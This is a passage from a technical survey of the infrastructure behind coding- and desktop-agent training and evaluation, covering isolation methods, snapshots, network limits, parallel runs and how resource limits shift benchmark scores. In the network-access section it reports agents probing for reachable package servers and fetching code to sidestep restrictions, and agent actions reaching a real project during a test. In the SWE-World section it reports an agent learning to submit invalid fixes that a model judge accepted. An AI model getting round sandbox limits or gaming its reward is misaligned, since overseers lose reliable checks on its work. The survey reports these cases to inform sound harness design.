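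During the rollout, the environment has to keep the agent's files and running programs from one action to the next. If the agent starts the shop's web server at step 12, the server should still be running at step 40. In Amazon's sampled runs, environments spent 74% to 91% of their lifetime waiting for the model. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*. About 90% of DeepSeek's environments used, on average, no more than 5% of the processor capacity they had requested. The median container lasted 17.4 minutes, and at least 1% lasted more than three hours. While an environment waits, others can use the idle processor, but the waiting environment still takes up memory.

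Scoring can go wrong even when the agent's work is sound. Yan and colleagues ran the 500 reference fixes of SWE-bench Verified under different conditions, and the verdict changed for 15 of them. Eleven of those changes occurred when the container had no outgoing network access. Before training, Amazon now checks that each task's reference fix passes and that an empty change fails. This check rejected two Verified tasks that passed with no change. An earlier version of the system could also report a failed command as successful if the reply arrived in two pieces, and the records don't show how often this happened.

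After scoring, the harness resets the environment or destroys it. The usual commands for restoring a code repository leave other changes in place, such as newly installed packages and running programs. Amazon's system can record these packages and programs at the start, compare them after scoring, and reuse the container only if it can restore them. On SWE-bench Verified, it needed a fresh container after only 8 of 64,199 checks (about 0.01%). On SWE-Gym, a training set of similar tasks, it needed one after 23.7% of checks, often because the tests had rebuilt parts of the software.

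Destroying the environment avoids leftover state, but a harness can fail to delete some of the containers it starts. If a rollout times out while its container is still starting, the container may become ready with no process left to use or delete it. In one of Amazon's stress tests, 5,904 such containers remained until the whole job ended.

### Containers, sandboxed containers and virtual machines

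The environment also has to protect the host machine and other agents' work. Containers share the host's kernel, so one flaw in it can let a program escape, according to *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security framework for agents. One remedy, often called a sandboxed container, is to use gVisor, a substitute kernel that handles most of the container's requests before they reach the real one. Another is Kata Containers, which runs the container in a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel.

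These lightweight machines, or microVMs, leave out most of the simulated hardware of a full virtual machine. Amazon developed one called Firecracker for its cloud services because it needed strong isolation between customers with overhead close to that of containers (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, *Firecracker*, 2020).

The container times below come from Yan and colleagues' tests of three systems. The figures for Firecracker and for QEMU, a common program for running full virtual machines, come from a summary of the *Firecracker* paper. The desktop figures come from *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

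| Method | Kernel | Start-up | Memory | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's | 1.5 to 2.5 seconds on a cluster | What the task uses | A kernel flaw or crash can affect every container on the machine |
| Container with gVisor | A substitute between the task and the host | Slightly longer than a plain container | Slightly more than a plain container | Slower file access, and some Linux software misbehaves |
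| MicroVM | Its own | 0.1 to 0.15 seconds to boot Firecracker | 3 MB of overhead, plus the system inside | Needs hardware support for virtual machines |
| Full virtual machine | Its own, with any operating system | 29 seconds for OSWorld's desktop | 131 MB of overhead with QEMU, plus the system inside (3.8 GB in total for OSWorld) | Heavy to store and run |

The start-up times aren't directly comparable because Firecracker's covers booting a small Linux system, while OSWorld's covers a whole desktop. The method of starting can also matter more than the kind of isolation. Yan and colleagues restored a microVM from a saved state in 0.08 seconds, faster than any of the three container systems, although the microVM was smaller. But in a burst of 10,000 requests, the same microVM system delivered only 7,740 usable environments, though they note that they may not have set it up well.

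Agents can crash a shared kernel by accident. At DeepSeek, one agent searched every file on the system for some text, read a special kernel file and triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. DeepSeek runs its containers inside larger virtual machines, which keeps such a crash from reaching the physical machine. MicroVMs isolate environments more strongly than containers, but fewer fit on one machine. DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one machine.

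The right isolation method depends largely on whose code shares the machine. Amazon runs code from its own models in ordinary containers and doesn't claim that they protect against malicious code on the same machine. Hosted agent services put many customers on the same machine, and *Tide* (2026) reports that they now favour one microVM per agent. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) uses no containers. It gives each task a separate view of the file system, which takes about 100 MB per environment, but this alone doesn't stop one task from interfering with another's running programs.

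gVisor's effect on speed is usually small for agents. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for healthcare, measured an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds per new connection and 20% to 40% more overhead when reading files in sequence, while each model call took half a second to three seconds. Compatibility is a bigger problem. The AI company Reflection used only gVisor at first, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). As it added more complicated tasks, including important external benchmarks, a growing number ran into missing Linux features and subtle bugs. Reflection moved those tasks to Kata microVMs. A tester who missed such a bug could easily blame the agent for the failure.

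### Layers, snapshots and pools of ready environments

Much of the start-up work is the same for every attempt at a task, so it makes sense to do it once and reuse the result. SWE-bench's images share their lower layers. DeepSeek goes further and keeps the operating system, the task's files and the agent's tools in separate layers, which it combines when an environment starts. In one week, its containers used 11,266 base images and 102,171 sets of task files. Because the tools are in their own layer, DeepSeek can update a tool by rebuilding that layer instead of every task image.

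Huang and colleagues tested this by replaying a recorded sequence of tool calls, so the model's speed couldn't affect the result. The run took 45 minutes when environments shared ready-made layers and 79 minutes when each unpacked the same files from an archive.

An environment can also start before its whole image has downloaded. In the container images that Huang and colleagues sampled, programs read only 4.2% to 13.3% of the data. With lazy loading, the machine downloads each part when a program first reads it. For a burst of 8,192 containers, this cut the time to finish all tasks from over 60 minutes to about 35, the same as when every image was already on the machines. Reflection also uses lazy loading, but notes that it can move some of the delay from start-up to the agent's first commands.

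#### What a snapshot saves

A snapshot is a saved state from which new environments can start. The simplest kind saves only the contents of the disk, so an online shop's files would survive, but its running web server and anything in memory would not. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) reports that several widely used agent platforms have this problem.

A full snapshot also includes memory. *OS-Wizard* (2026), a system for training desktop agents, writes one as

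$$C = (Q, M)$$

where $Q$ is the disk image and $M$ holds the contents of memory and the state of the processor and devices. The two have to come from the same moment. Otherwise, a program might remember saving a file that the restored disk doesn't contain. These snapshots can be large, since each *OS-Wizard* desktop has 8 GiB of memory.

DeepSeek uses full snapshots when it interrupts a training job to free graphics processors for other work. It saves each microVM's memory to disk, shuts the microVM down, and restores it when the rollout continues. For containers, it freezes the running programs and moves their memory to disk.

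Copying a desktop while it is running is harder. *TClone* (2026) explains that cloning a whole virtual machine takes a lot of computing resources, while container tools often fail to copy parts of the desktop, such as browser profiles and background services.

#### Keeping environments ready

A warm pool is a set of environments that have already started and are ready for use. Yan and colleagues tested a warm pool in three pairs of training runs, using it only for the containers that grade finished work. The typical wait for a grading container fell from 6.2 seconds to 0.12 seconds.

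The tests didn't show whether the pool speeds up training. Runs with it reached the 24th step 9.4% sooner, but in two of the three pairs, most of that lead came from a first step about 400 seconds shorter, far more than the grading waits that the pool removed. Later steps averaged 8.7 seconds shorter with the pool, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 38.4 seconds shorter to 21 seconds longer. With the pool, the job also reserved 2.46 times as much processor time for its environments, mostly for containers that sat unused. A shorter idle limit would probably have reduced this waste, but Amazon still leaves the pool off by default.

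Pools work less well when tasks vary, because a ready environment helps only if it contains the right software. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a set of small snapshots, because a single snapshot with everything an agent might need is too large to start quickly. The system learns from past agent code which packages and data to put in each snapshot, so that together they cover most requests.

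### The rollout infrastructure tax

Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared how long rollouts take on different platforms. They leave out the time for the model and for calculating the reward, and call the rest the "rollout infrastructure tax". For a rollout with $S$ actions, it is

$$T_{\text{create}} + T_{\text{ready}} + \sum_{i=1}^{S} T_{\text{action},i} + T_{\text{orchestration}}$$

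Here $T_{\text{create}}$ is the time to create the environment, and $T_{\text{ready}}$ is the wait until the first action can run. $T_{\text{action},i}$ is the time to carry out action $i$ and return the result, and $T_{\text{orchestration}}$ is the delay added by the software that manages the environments. $T_{\text{create}}$ and $T_{\text{ready}}$ occur once per rollout, so they matter most when the rollout is short. Delays in handling actions add up over a long rollout.

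The study covers four kinds of platform: a single container, a commercial hosted sandbox, containers under Kubernetes (a program that distributes containers across a cluster), and a cloud virtual machine. Graviet and colleagues ran three workloads on each, with 100 trials per combination:

- The lightest workload runs a minimal command.
- The middle one inspects code in attrs, a Python library that is already in the environment.
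- The heaviest downloads a version of attrs with a known bug, inspects the code, applies a fix and runs the tests.

The hosted sandbox had the fastest cold starts, followed by the single container, Kubernetes and the cloud virtual machine. Cold-start times differed by a factor of up to 110, but on the heaviest workload the virtual machine took only about 1.9 times as long as the hosted sandbox.

The ratio can fall this far even if the start-up times stay the same. Suppose one platform starts in 0.2 seconds and another in 22, a ratio of 110. If both then spend 24 seconds downloading code and running tests, the totals are 24.2 and 46 seconds, a ratio of 1.9.

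Graviet and colleagues also timed sequences of 10, 50 and 150 actions. For the longest, they projected the total for $N$ rollouts from the time $L_s$, in seconds, that one takes on platform $s$:

$$H_s(N) = \frac{N \cdot L_s}{3600}$$

The result is in worker-hours, where one worker-hour is one environment being busy for one hour. The table shows the projection for one million rollouts. Its worker-hours differ slightly from the formula's result because the times are rounded.

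| Platform | Time per 150-action rollout | Worker-hours for one million rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 23.4 seconds | 6,495 |
| Slowest | 42.5 seconds | 11,811 |
| Difference | 19.1 seconds | 5,316 |

The totals include the time that the commands themselves take, so only the difference between platforms is clearly avoidable. The 19.1 seconds come to 0.13 seconds for each of the 150 actions, but Graviet and colleagues calculate that even an extra tenth of a second per action adds 4,167 worker-hours to a million rollouts.

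#### How much the tax matters

All five authors work for Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes, the kind of platform that had the fastest cold starts. They also left out improvements such as loading images onto the machines in advance, which a company running its own cluster would probably use. The commands were fixed, so the study doesn't include the long builds and unexpected failures of real rollouts.

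Leaving out the model makes the difference look much more important than it is. At DeepSeek, the median container lasts 17.4 minutes, so 19 seconds is less than 2% of that time. A million rollouts of that length would occupy environments for 290,000 hours, compared with the 5,316 hours in the table. At OpenAI's container price of $1.44 an hour, those 5,316 hours would cost about $7,700, or less than a cent per rollout.

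Measurements by Yan and colleagues at Amazon support this. They traced what delayed each training step and found that getting environments for rollouts took at most 0.9% of the time, getting fresh containers for grading took 4.5% to 6.8%, and running the tests took 8% to 11% with one set of tests and 38% with two. Faster tests could therefore save much more time than faster starts. *LEGO-RL* (2026), another training system for coding agents, also found that the agent's own work takes most of the time. Setup and scoring were short on average but occasionally very slow.

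Graviet and colleagues' finding matters more for short rollouts. If the whole attempt takes a minute, 19 seconds is almost a third of it.

### Why desktop environments are heavier

A coding task needs a repository and some libraries, while a desktop task needs an operating system with a screen, a browser and office programs. OSWorld's virtual machine takes up 31 GB of disk space in *CUA-Lite*'s measurements. The macOS image in *MacAgentBench* (2026) is larger, at 52 GB, and copying it for each task took about five minutes.

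Copy-on-write avoids most of this copying. All the virtual machines read from one base image, and each stores only the parts it changes. In *MacAgentBench*, this cut start-up time to under 30 seconds and disk space per desktop to about 1 GB. *OSGym* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the same method for 24 GB desktops and reduced disk use by 88%.

Lazy loading causes more trouble on desktops because opening an office program reads many files at once. A disk created from a snapshot in Amazon's cloud is slow until all its data has arrived from a separate storage service, according to AWS's *Initialize Amazon EBS volumes*. That is why LibreOffice took a minute to open on OSWorld's new machines. XLANG Lab cut the image from 50 GB to 25 GB to reduce the delay.

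Customers can also pay for a faster download, at up to 300 MiB per second for each disk. A full 25 GB would then take about 80 seconds. But the combined rate for all the disks being created in a region can't exceed 5,000 MiB per second. If XLANG Lab started 50 desktops at once, the most it runs in parallel, each disk would get 100 MiB per second and take about four minutes to download.

Memory usually limits how many running desktops fit on a machine, because each desktop needs its memory throughout but rarely needs the processor at the same moment as the others. In Qin and colleagues' tests, a machine with 96 processor cores and 192 GB of memory ran 36 desktops at $2.10 each per day. A machine with the same number of cores but 768 GB of memory ran 128 at $0.78 each. At the lower price, a 75-minute rollout costs about 4 cents if the machine is always full. OpenAI charges $1.80 for a container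 over the same period.

*CUA-Lite* avoids the virtual machine altogether by rebuilding OSWorld's desktop as a container:

| | OSWorld's virtual machine | Container version |
|---|---|---|
| Disk | 31 GB | 6.8 GB |
| Memory in use | 3.8 GB | 0.6 GB |
| Cold start | 29.3 seconds | 21.3 seconds |

Thirteen models scored about the same in the container as in the virtual machine. Over 332 tasks, their scores differed by 2.7 points on average and 5 at most, and the models ranked in almost the same order. The container therefore looks like a good substitute for the virtual machine in training and rough comparisons, though 5 points is more than the gap between many leading models. A Linux container can't replace a virtual machine for Windows or macOS tasks, because it can't supply those systems' kernels.

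### How much of the internet to allow

Programmers download packages and look things up online, so an agent without internet access works under unusual conditions. With open access, it can copy a published solution or affect people outside the test. In October 2026, AISI reported that an agent's actions reached a real software project during a test with open internet access.

Real online services can also prevent a full reset, because the harness can restore only its own machine. Some OSWorld tasks need a Google account, and Google may require proof of identity when the account appears to log in from a new device. According to OSWorld's user guide, its developers have no permanent solution to this problem. Two testers who share an account can overwrite each other's files.

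Many systems allow only the network connections a task needs. For example, DeepSeek's training software can let an agent install Python packages while blocking JavaScript ones. Reflection sends package requests to its own copies of the public package collections, which can be frozen as of a chosen date. *LEGO-RL* puts everything the tests need into the image so that an outage can't change the reward.

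Even limited network access can expose solutions. At DeepSeek, agents searched the network for reachable package servers. They used a service for the Go programming language to fetch code hosted on GitHub, and installed newer versions of packages that might already contain the feature they were supposed to write. Providing a copy of the package collection from before the feature was added would prevent agents from installing the newer versions, but not from searching for servers or fetching code from GitHub.

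The block itself also needs testing. At Amazon, Yan and colleagues found that six containers labelled as having no outgoing internet access could all reach the internet. The label had no effect unless a modified version of the software had installed the block. In another check, an unrelated container could send commands into environments whose outgoing traffic was blocked. During grading, such commands could have changed the files and the reward. Amazon now requires a password-like token for these commands, and its software no longer applies the label without installing the block.

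## Running many rollouts at once, for testing and for training

Rollouts don't depend on each other, so a tester with enough machines can in principle finish a whole benchmark in the time its longest task takes. In practice, adding machines speeds up testing less than one would expect and can change the scores. Training takes far more rollouts than testing, and one slow rollout can leave dozens of expensive processors idle.

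### OSWorld's move to the cloud

The first OSWorld testers ran the benchmark on their own computers, using files XLANG Lab gave them for VMware, a commercial program for running virtual machines. In theory they could run several desktops at once, but VMware used so much of an ordinary computer's capacity that a run took far too long. VMware also became harder to download after Broadcom bought it.

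In the summer of 2024, XLANG Lab put the virtual machines inside Docker containers. Each desktop was still a full virtual machine, now run by QEMU, but one server could run 8 or even 16 of them at once. Whether it could run more depended on its capacity.

WindowsAgentArena, a benchmark of Windows tasks, then used rented cloud machines to cut an evaluation from more than ten hours to 20 minutes. XLANG Lab credits WindowsAgentArena with the idea and used it for OSWorld-Verified, which runs up to 50 desktops at once on Amazon's cloud. The lab says an evaluation that took over ten hours now takes minutes.

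That is true only for fast agents. Ten hours of work takes 12 minutes when divided among 50 machines, but many agents need much longer than ten hours. An agent that averages 15 minutes per task would need about 90 hours for 361 tasks, or 1.8 hours on 50 machines that are never idle.

Parallel runs also strain the services the machines share. XLANG Lab used to keep the task files on Google Drive, which blocked access for everyone when there were too many downloads. The lab moved the files to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets.

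### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

XLANG Lab had to speed up only one benchmark, but Princeton's HAL leaderboard covers nine, from web browsing and coding to science and customer service. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) describes the harness that runs them all. To use it, a scaffold needs only one Python function that accepts a task and returns the agent's response. The harness starts the machines, records every call to the model, adds up the cost, scores the results and deletes the machines.

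A developer can try an agent on a single computer, then use the same harness to run it on hundreds of virtual machines in Microsoft's cloud. Kapoor and colleagues say this cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. They ran 21,730 rollouts with nine models for about $40,000, or about $1.84 per rollout.

Evaluating one model cost $13 on average with ScienceAgentBench, the cheapest benchmark, and more than $450 with Online Mind2Web. Kapoor and colleagues didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half as much as all their other evaluations combined. Running agents in parallel doesn't lower these costs, because it doesn't change how many tokens they use.

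#### What the logs revealed

There were too many trajectories for people to read, so Kapoor and colleagues had a language model search 1,634 of them for particular kinds of behaviour, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. In roughly 40% of the failed tasks, the agent ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser, an unavailable file or a missing code library. The agent might have failed many of these tasks anyway, but a reader couldn't tell from the scores alone that anything was wrong with the environment.

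Some faults came from combining a scaffold with a benchmark. Agents on AssistantBench are supposed to return an empty answer if they can't find the information, but the scaffold's instructions were to write an answer anyway and mark it as unsuccessful in a separate field. Some models then explained why they were giving up, and the evaluator treated the explanation as an answer.

The most expensive fault was in a scaffold from the official code for TAU-bench, a customer service benchmark. The worked examples it gave the model included actual tasks from the test. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and had to discard the results. A harness that finishes in hours can use up the whole budget before anyone reads a log, so it makes sense to run a few tasks first and read their trajectories.

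The models could also change. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model with another version under the same name, without notice. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, could by default return answers from differently compressed versions of one model. Two rollouts in the same batch might therefore have used slightly different models.

### Why a parallel run takes longer than expected

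In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 with their scaffold, Agent S3, ten times on each of 361 OSWorld tasks. A model then picked the best of the ten attempts at each task, which raised the success rate from 62.6% to 69.9%.

The experiment needed 3,610 rollouts, which took 891 seconds each on average. Four host computers managed the desktops, and each could handle 40 at once, for a total of 160. If all 160 places had been busy throughout, the rollouts would have taken

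$$\frac{3{,}610 \times 891\ \text{seconds}}{160} \approx 20{,}100\ \text{seconds} \approx 5.6\ \text{hours}$$

They actually took 15 hours and 54 minutes, nearly three times as long, so on average only about 56 rollouts were running at once.

One possible reason for the gap is that the 891 seconds leave out the time to start a desktop, copy in the files, score the result and delete the machine. To explain the whole gap, this overhead would have to be about 27 minutes per rollout, which is hard to believe. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues may also have started fewer than 160 desktops, since they give 40 only as the number each host can support.

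Stragglers, the rollouts that take much longer than the rest, could explain some of the delay, depending on how the work was organised. If all the rollouts wait in a single queue and the next one starts whenever a place is free, the run ends at most one rollout's length after the ideal 5.6 hours. A straggler could then cause a ten-hour delay only by running for about ten hours itself. But if the tester goes through the benchmark ten times and waits for every task to finish before starting again, the delays from each pass's stragglers add up.

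Slow replies from the model's provider lengthened some rollouts. The median was 626 seconds, well below the average of 891, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues attribute the difference to delays at the provider. Their timings for the final selection support this, since that step uses only calls to a model and no desktops, yet it took 226 seconds per task on average against a median of 54. These delays can't explain the missing ten hours by themselves, because the 891-second average already includes them.

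The length of a single rollout is therefore a poor basis for estimating a run of this size. Anyone planning one should do a short trial with all the machines and count how many rollouts finish per hour.

### How machines and time limits change scores

An overloaded machine can also make an agent fail a task it would otherwise pass. XLANG Lab says that OSWorld scores had come to depend on the speed of the tester's computer. When the lab moved to the cloud, it had to adjust the pause after each action for different types of machine.

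#### Memory and processor limits

Anthropic's tests with Terminal-Bench 2.0 provide the best evidence on this. Anthropic began them because its scores didn't match the official leaderboard and up to 6% of tasks were failing through container errors. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task. Anthropic's cluster gave each container exactly that amount and stopped any container that needed more, even briefly. The leaderboard's container provider lets containers exceed the amount temporarily.

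Anthropic then ran the same model and scaffold under six settings, from the strict limit to no limit. The table shows three of them.

| Resources allowed | Tasks lost to infrastructure errors | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | (baseline) |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | Within random variation |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Allowing three times the resources prevented most of the crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the agents that crashed were going to fail anyway. Removing the limit reduced errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4, so agents must have been solving tasks that they couldn't solve with less memory.

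In one task, for example, the agent has to fit a statistical model to some data. Some agents start by installing many data science libraries. Under the strict memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any code. Other agents write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, and the limit doesn't affect them. A tester who sets the limit therefore also decides, probably without knowing it, which approach scores better.

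Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify, for each task, both the resources a container is guaranteed and a higher limit at which it is stopped. These should be close enough that scores at the two levels differ only by random variation. Anthropic also advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the testers used matching settings.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers adopted Anthropic's method for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with plenty of spare capacity and then chose limits that didn't affect the results.

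#### Time limits and slow services

More time makes a task easier, so a leaderboard has to give everyone the same amount. In September 2025, the company OpenBlock Labs submitted a result that would have taken first place on Terminal-Bench. According to a notice from Terminal-Bench (2025), the company had changed the time limits, which the rules forbid. It cooperated with the maintainers, who later put the company back on the leaderboard.

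Even with identical time limits, some agents get less done because their model provider is slow. Suppose an agent has 30 minutes and needs 200 replies from the model. If each reply takes two seconds longer on a busy afternoon, the agent loses almost seven minutes. Anthropic noticed that success rates varied with the time of day and suspects slower replies are the reason, but it hasn't measured the effect. It suggests repeating a test at different hours and on different days.

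Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has given agents their time limit so that they can plan their work. Even with the eight-hour limit in version 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

#### How much this matters for rankings

Infrastructure problems often occur alongside other faults. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 that found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. After the repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points. The largest gains came from tasks with outdated software, unsuitable resource limits or faulty instructions, according to Terminal-Bench (2026), so only part of the increase is due to corrected resource limits.

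The agents' ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.958 between the old and new orders. Comparing scores from different testers is riskier, because they may use different memory limits, time limits and providers.

Faulty tasks also waste money. Buchanan and colleagues calculate that 28.8% of the tokens used in failed attempts at the 28 tasks went into work that proved solvable in the repaired version.

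### Why training needs so many rollouts

Software for running large tests can also serve for training. In November 2025, Terminal-Bench's maintainers released Harbor, a new harness that can run thousands of containers in the cloud and use them to improve agents as well as test them. According to Terminal-Bench (2025), agent developers had been asking how to do both.

A training program usually needs several attempts at each task, because it learns by comparing them. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, use a common rule for this. If a model makes $K$ attempts at a task and attempt $i$ earns reward $R_i$, the program calculates

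$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

which is the attempt's reward minus the average reward of the others. The program then makes the actions in attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those in attempts with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

Suppose two of eight attempts pass, with a reward of 1 each. A passing attempt gets $1 - 1/7$, or about 0.86, and a failing one gets $0 - 2/7$, or about −0.29. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every value is 0 and the rollouts provide no training signal.

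Wu and colleagues make eight attempts at each of 64 tasks before each model update, so they need up to 512 environments at once. Their training runs last 270 or 400 updates, which takes about 138,000 or 205,000 rollouts. That is at least six times as many as Kapoor and colleagues needed for all nine of their benchmarks.

Two machines run these environments, each with 128 processor cores and about 500 GB of memory. Each container reserves 8% of a core and 300 MiB of memory, so all 512 together reserve 41 cores and 150 GiB. These small reservations work because the environments spend most of their time waiting for the model. But many containers may start their tests at the same moment and slow each other down.

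The model needs much more expensive hardware. Wu and colleagues used 64 of Nvidia's A100 graphics processors for a model with 14 billion parameters and 128 for one with 32 billion, and each training run took six to eight days. To keep these processors busy, they stored all the container images on the machines in advance and started the next batch of containers while the program was still updating the model. Each of the 512 rollouts in a batch began as soon as its own container was ready.

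They also found a way for the model to learn from groups in which every attempt fails. The model compares its failed attempts in pairs, and those that came closer to a solution get a small extra reward. This needs no new rollouts but makes training take about 20% longer. With the smaller model, it raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 32.1% to 34.7% after 400 updates.

### Stragglers and asynchronous training

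In the simplest form of training, the program waits for every rollout in a batch to finish before it updates the model. Large batches almost always contain a very slow one. At DeepSeek, at least 1% of containers lasted more than three hours. If each rollout has a 1% chance of taking that long, independently of the others, a batch of 512 has a $1 - 0.99^{512}$, or 99.4%, chance of containing at least one such rollout.

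The table shows a hypothetical batch of 512 rollouts on 64 graphics processors. All but one of the rollouts finish within 20 minutes, and the last takes 50 minutes. An update takes 10 minutes.

| Minutes | Waiting for every rollout | Asynchronous training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 511 rollouts finish | 511 rollouts finish |
| 20 to 30 | Almost all processors are idle | The program updates the model with the 63 complete tasks |
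| 30 to 50 | Almost all processors are idle | The updated model works on the next batch while the straggler finishes |
| 50 to 60 | The program updates the model | The program updates the model again, now including the straggler's task |

The synchronous program makes one update in an hour and leaves its processors almost idle for half of that time, wasting about 32 processor-hours. The asynchronous program makes two updates in the same hour without waiting for the slowest rollout.

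The drawback is that some of the training data is outdated. The second update includes the straggler's task, but the model that attempted it predates the first update. The rule for learning from rewards assumes that the current model chose the actions, but an update can make a common action rare or a rare one common.

Training programs can correct for this by comparing the probabilities that the two versions give to the same action:

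$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid h)}$$

Here $a$ is the action, $h$ is everything the agent had seen up to that point, and $\pi$ is the probability that the model chooses $a$. If the old version chose a command 20% of the time and the new version chooses it 30% of the time, $\rho$ is 1.5. The program multiplies the action's value by this ratio, but usually limits the ratio so that one old rollout can't change the model too much. Wu and colleagues set the upper limit at 1.28. If a successful action's ratio is already above the limit, the program doesn't make the action any more likely.

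The correction becomes unreliable when the two versions differ a lot, so developers usually limit how many updates old a rollout may be. If the limit is strict, long rollouts are the most likely to be too old by the time they finish, and discarding them gives the model less practice with tasks that need many steps.

A simpler remedy is to stop long rollouts early. Wu and colleagues found that more than 95% of successful rollouts took fewer than 40 steps, so they lowered the limit in training from 50 to 40. Training became faster and the results improved. But under a 40-step limit, a model can't earn rewards for learning tasks that take 100 steps, so this remedy suits short tasks best.

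### Lighter isolation with SWE-MiniSandbox

Some researchers run tasks without containers to avoid the overhead. *SWE-MiniSandbox* uses two standard Linux features to give each task its own view of the file system, then unpacks the repository and a small Python environment from compressed archives.

The archives for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified take up 89 GB, compared with 605 GB for ordinary Docker images. Much of this saving is possible with containers too, since Epoch AI's Docker images for the whole of SWE-bench take up 67 GiB.

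The speedup is harder to match, but it depends on how busy the machine is. The times below are averages in seconds, and each rollout time includes setup.

| Environments at once | Training machines | Docker setup | Docker rollout | MiniSandbox setup | MiniSandbox rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 67 | 350 | 11 | 228 |
| 128 | 1 | 87 | 361 | 20 | 236 |
| 256 | 1 | 124 | 431 | 116 | 551 |
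| 256 | 2 | 114 | 416 | 21 | 259 |

With 128 environments on one machine, MiniSandbox rollouts took about a third less time than Docker rollouts, but with 256 they took 28% more. MiniSandbox runs its environments on the machine that trains the model, so they share its resources with everything else running there, while the Docker containers ran on a separate server. Adding a second machine eliminated the slowdown.

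Models learned about equally well with Docker and MiniSandbox. Three small models reached 8.6%, 12.4% and 16.4% on SWE-bench Verified when trained with Docker, and 9.2%, 11.8% and 16.8% when trained with MiniSandbox. The largest difference is three tasks out of 500. These experiments don't rule out that stronger models may do more complicated things that need a real container.

The light isolation also limits which tasks can be used. MiniSandbox works only on Linux and is unsuitable for untrusted code or for tasks that change the operating system. Of the about 50,000 tasks in the training set SWE-smith, roughly 20,000 remained, because the others didn't pass their own tests after a standard installation. Some of those might work with more effort.

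MiniSandbox is less reliable for final scores. On nine Verified tasks, many tests failed in it for reasons that were hard to find, so its developers ignored those failures and counted the tasks as passed. When they scored two models' patches in both MiniSandbox and the official harness, MiniSandbox accepted 7 patches from one model and 11 from the other that the official harness rejected.

### A model in place of the container

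*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) goes further and avoids running the project's code at all. Many of a coding agent's actions only search, read or edit files, and SWE-World carries these out normally because they need no special software. When the agent runs a program, a language model predicts the output, including any error messages. When the agent submits its patch, a second model predicts the test results and labels the patch as passing or failing.

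In the shop example, the agent could open the checkout file and change the comparison as usual. If it then tried to run a script that orders goods for exactly 50 dollars, the first model would read the script and the changed code and predict what the script would print, without the script being run. To help with the prediction, Sun and colleagues also give the first model the real fix, which the agent can't see.

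The main saving is in preparing tasks. Nobody has to get old software installed, so tasks can come from projects that can't be built in a container. Sun and colleagues collected 16,600 tasks from 3,763 repositories, compared with 6,500 tasks from 1,429 repositories in SWE-rebench, an earlier Docker-based collection. But the total cost may not fall much, because the two predicting models need graphics processors. Sun and colleagues also had to record many real Docker runs to train the models.

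#### How good the predictions are

To test the predicted output, Sun and colleagues gave it to an agent and scored the agent's patches with real tests. With real command output, the agent solved 68.4% of SWE-bench Verified. It solved 60.2% with predictions from a 72-billion-parameter model and 55.2% with predictions from a 32-billion-parameter model. Wrong predictions therefore lowered the agent's score by at least 8 points.

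The larger of the models that predict test results agreed with the real tests 77% of the time, and 22% of the patches it accepted would have failed them. Such a model is too unreliable to replace the tests in a benchmark, but training can tolerate some errors. Sun and colleagues collected 5,700 trajectories in SWE-World and 5,700 in Docker, and trained the same model separately on each set. It scored 52.2% with the SWE-World trajectories and 51.4% with the Docker ones, a difference of only four tasks.

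Adding reinforcement learning in SWE-World raised the score to 55.0%. The model had scored 6.2% before any of this training. Sun and colleagues measured all these scores with real tests.

Errors in the predicted test results can also lead to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. In one experiment, a model judged the patches without first reasoning in writing. After about 20 updates, the agent's rollouts became much shorter because it had learned to submit quick, invalid fixes that the judge accepted. Training remained stable with a judge that reasoned first.

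Sun and colleagues report a still higher score, 68.2%, when the judge picks the best of eight attempts. They say the judge's input includes the benchmark's hidden tests and the real fix. If the judge had both when it picked, the 68.2% isn't comparable with the scores of agents that have neither, and no user with a new bug could get the same benefit.

#### Browsers and desktops

For desktops, the nearest equivalent to SWE-MiniSandbox is *CUA-Lite*'s container version of OSWorld. SWE-World's approach would be harder to transfer. A coding agent's edits take little compute to carry out for real, so a model has to predict only the output of programs. On a website or desktop, almost every click runs a program and changes the screen. A model would have to predict each new screen in enough detail for the agent to click in the right place, and its predictions would have to reflect what the agent had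 saved hundreds of steps earlier.

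## How to measure agents with fewer rollouts

Prompt caching and batched actions make each rollout cheaper. A tester can save more by running fewer rollouts or ending them sooner, but this makes the scores less certain. Many published scores are already too uncertain to rank the leading agents.

### How far a score can move by chance

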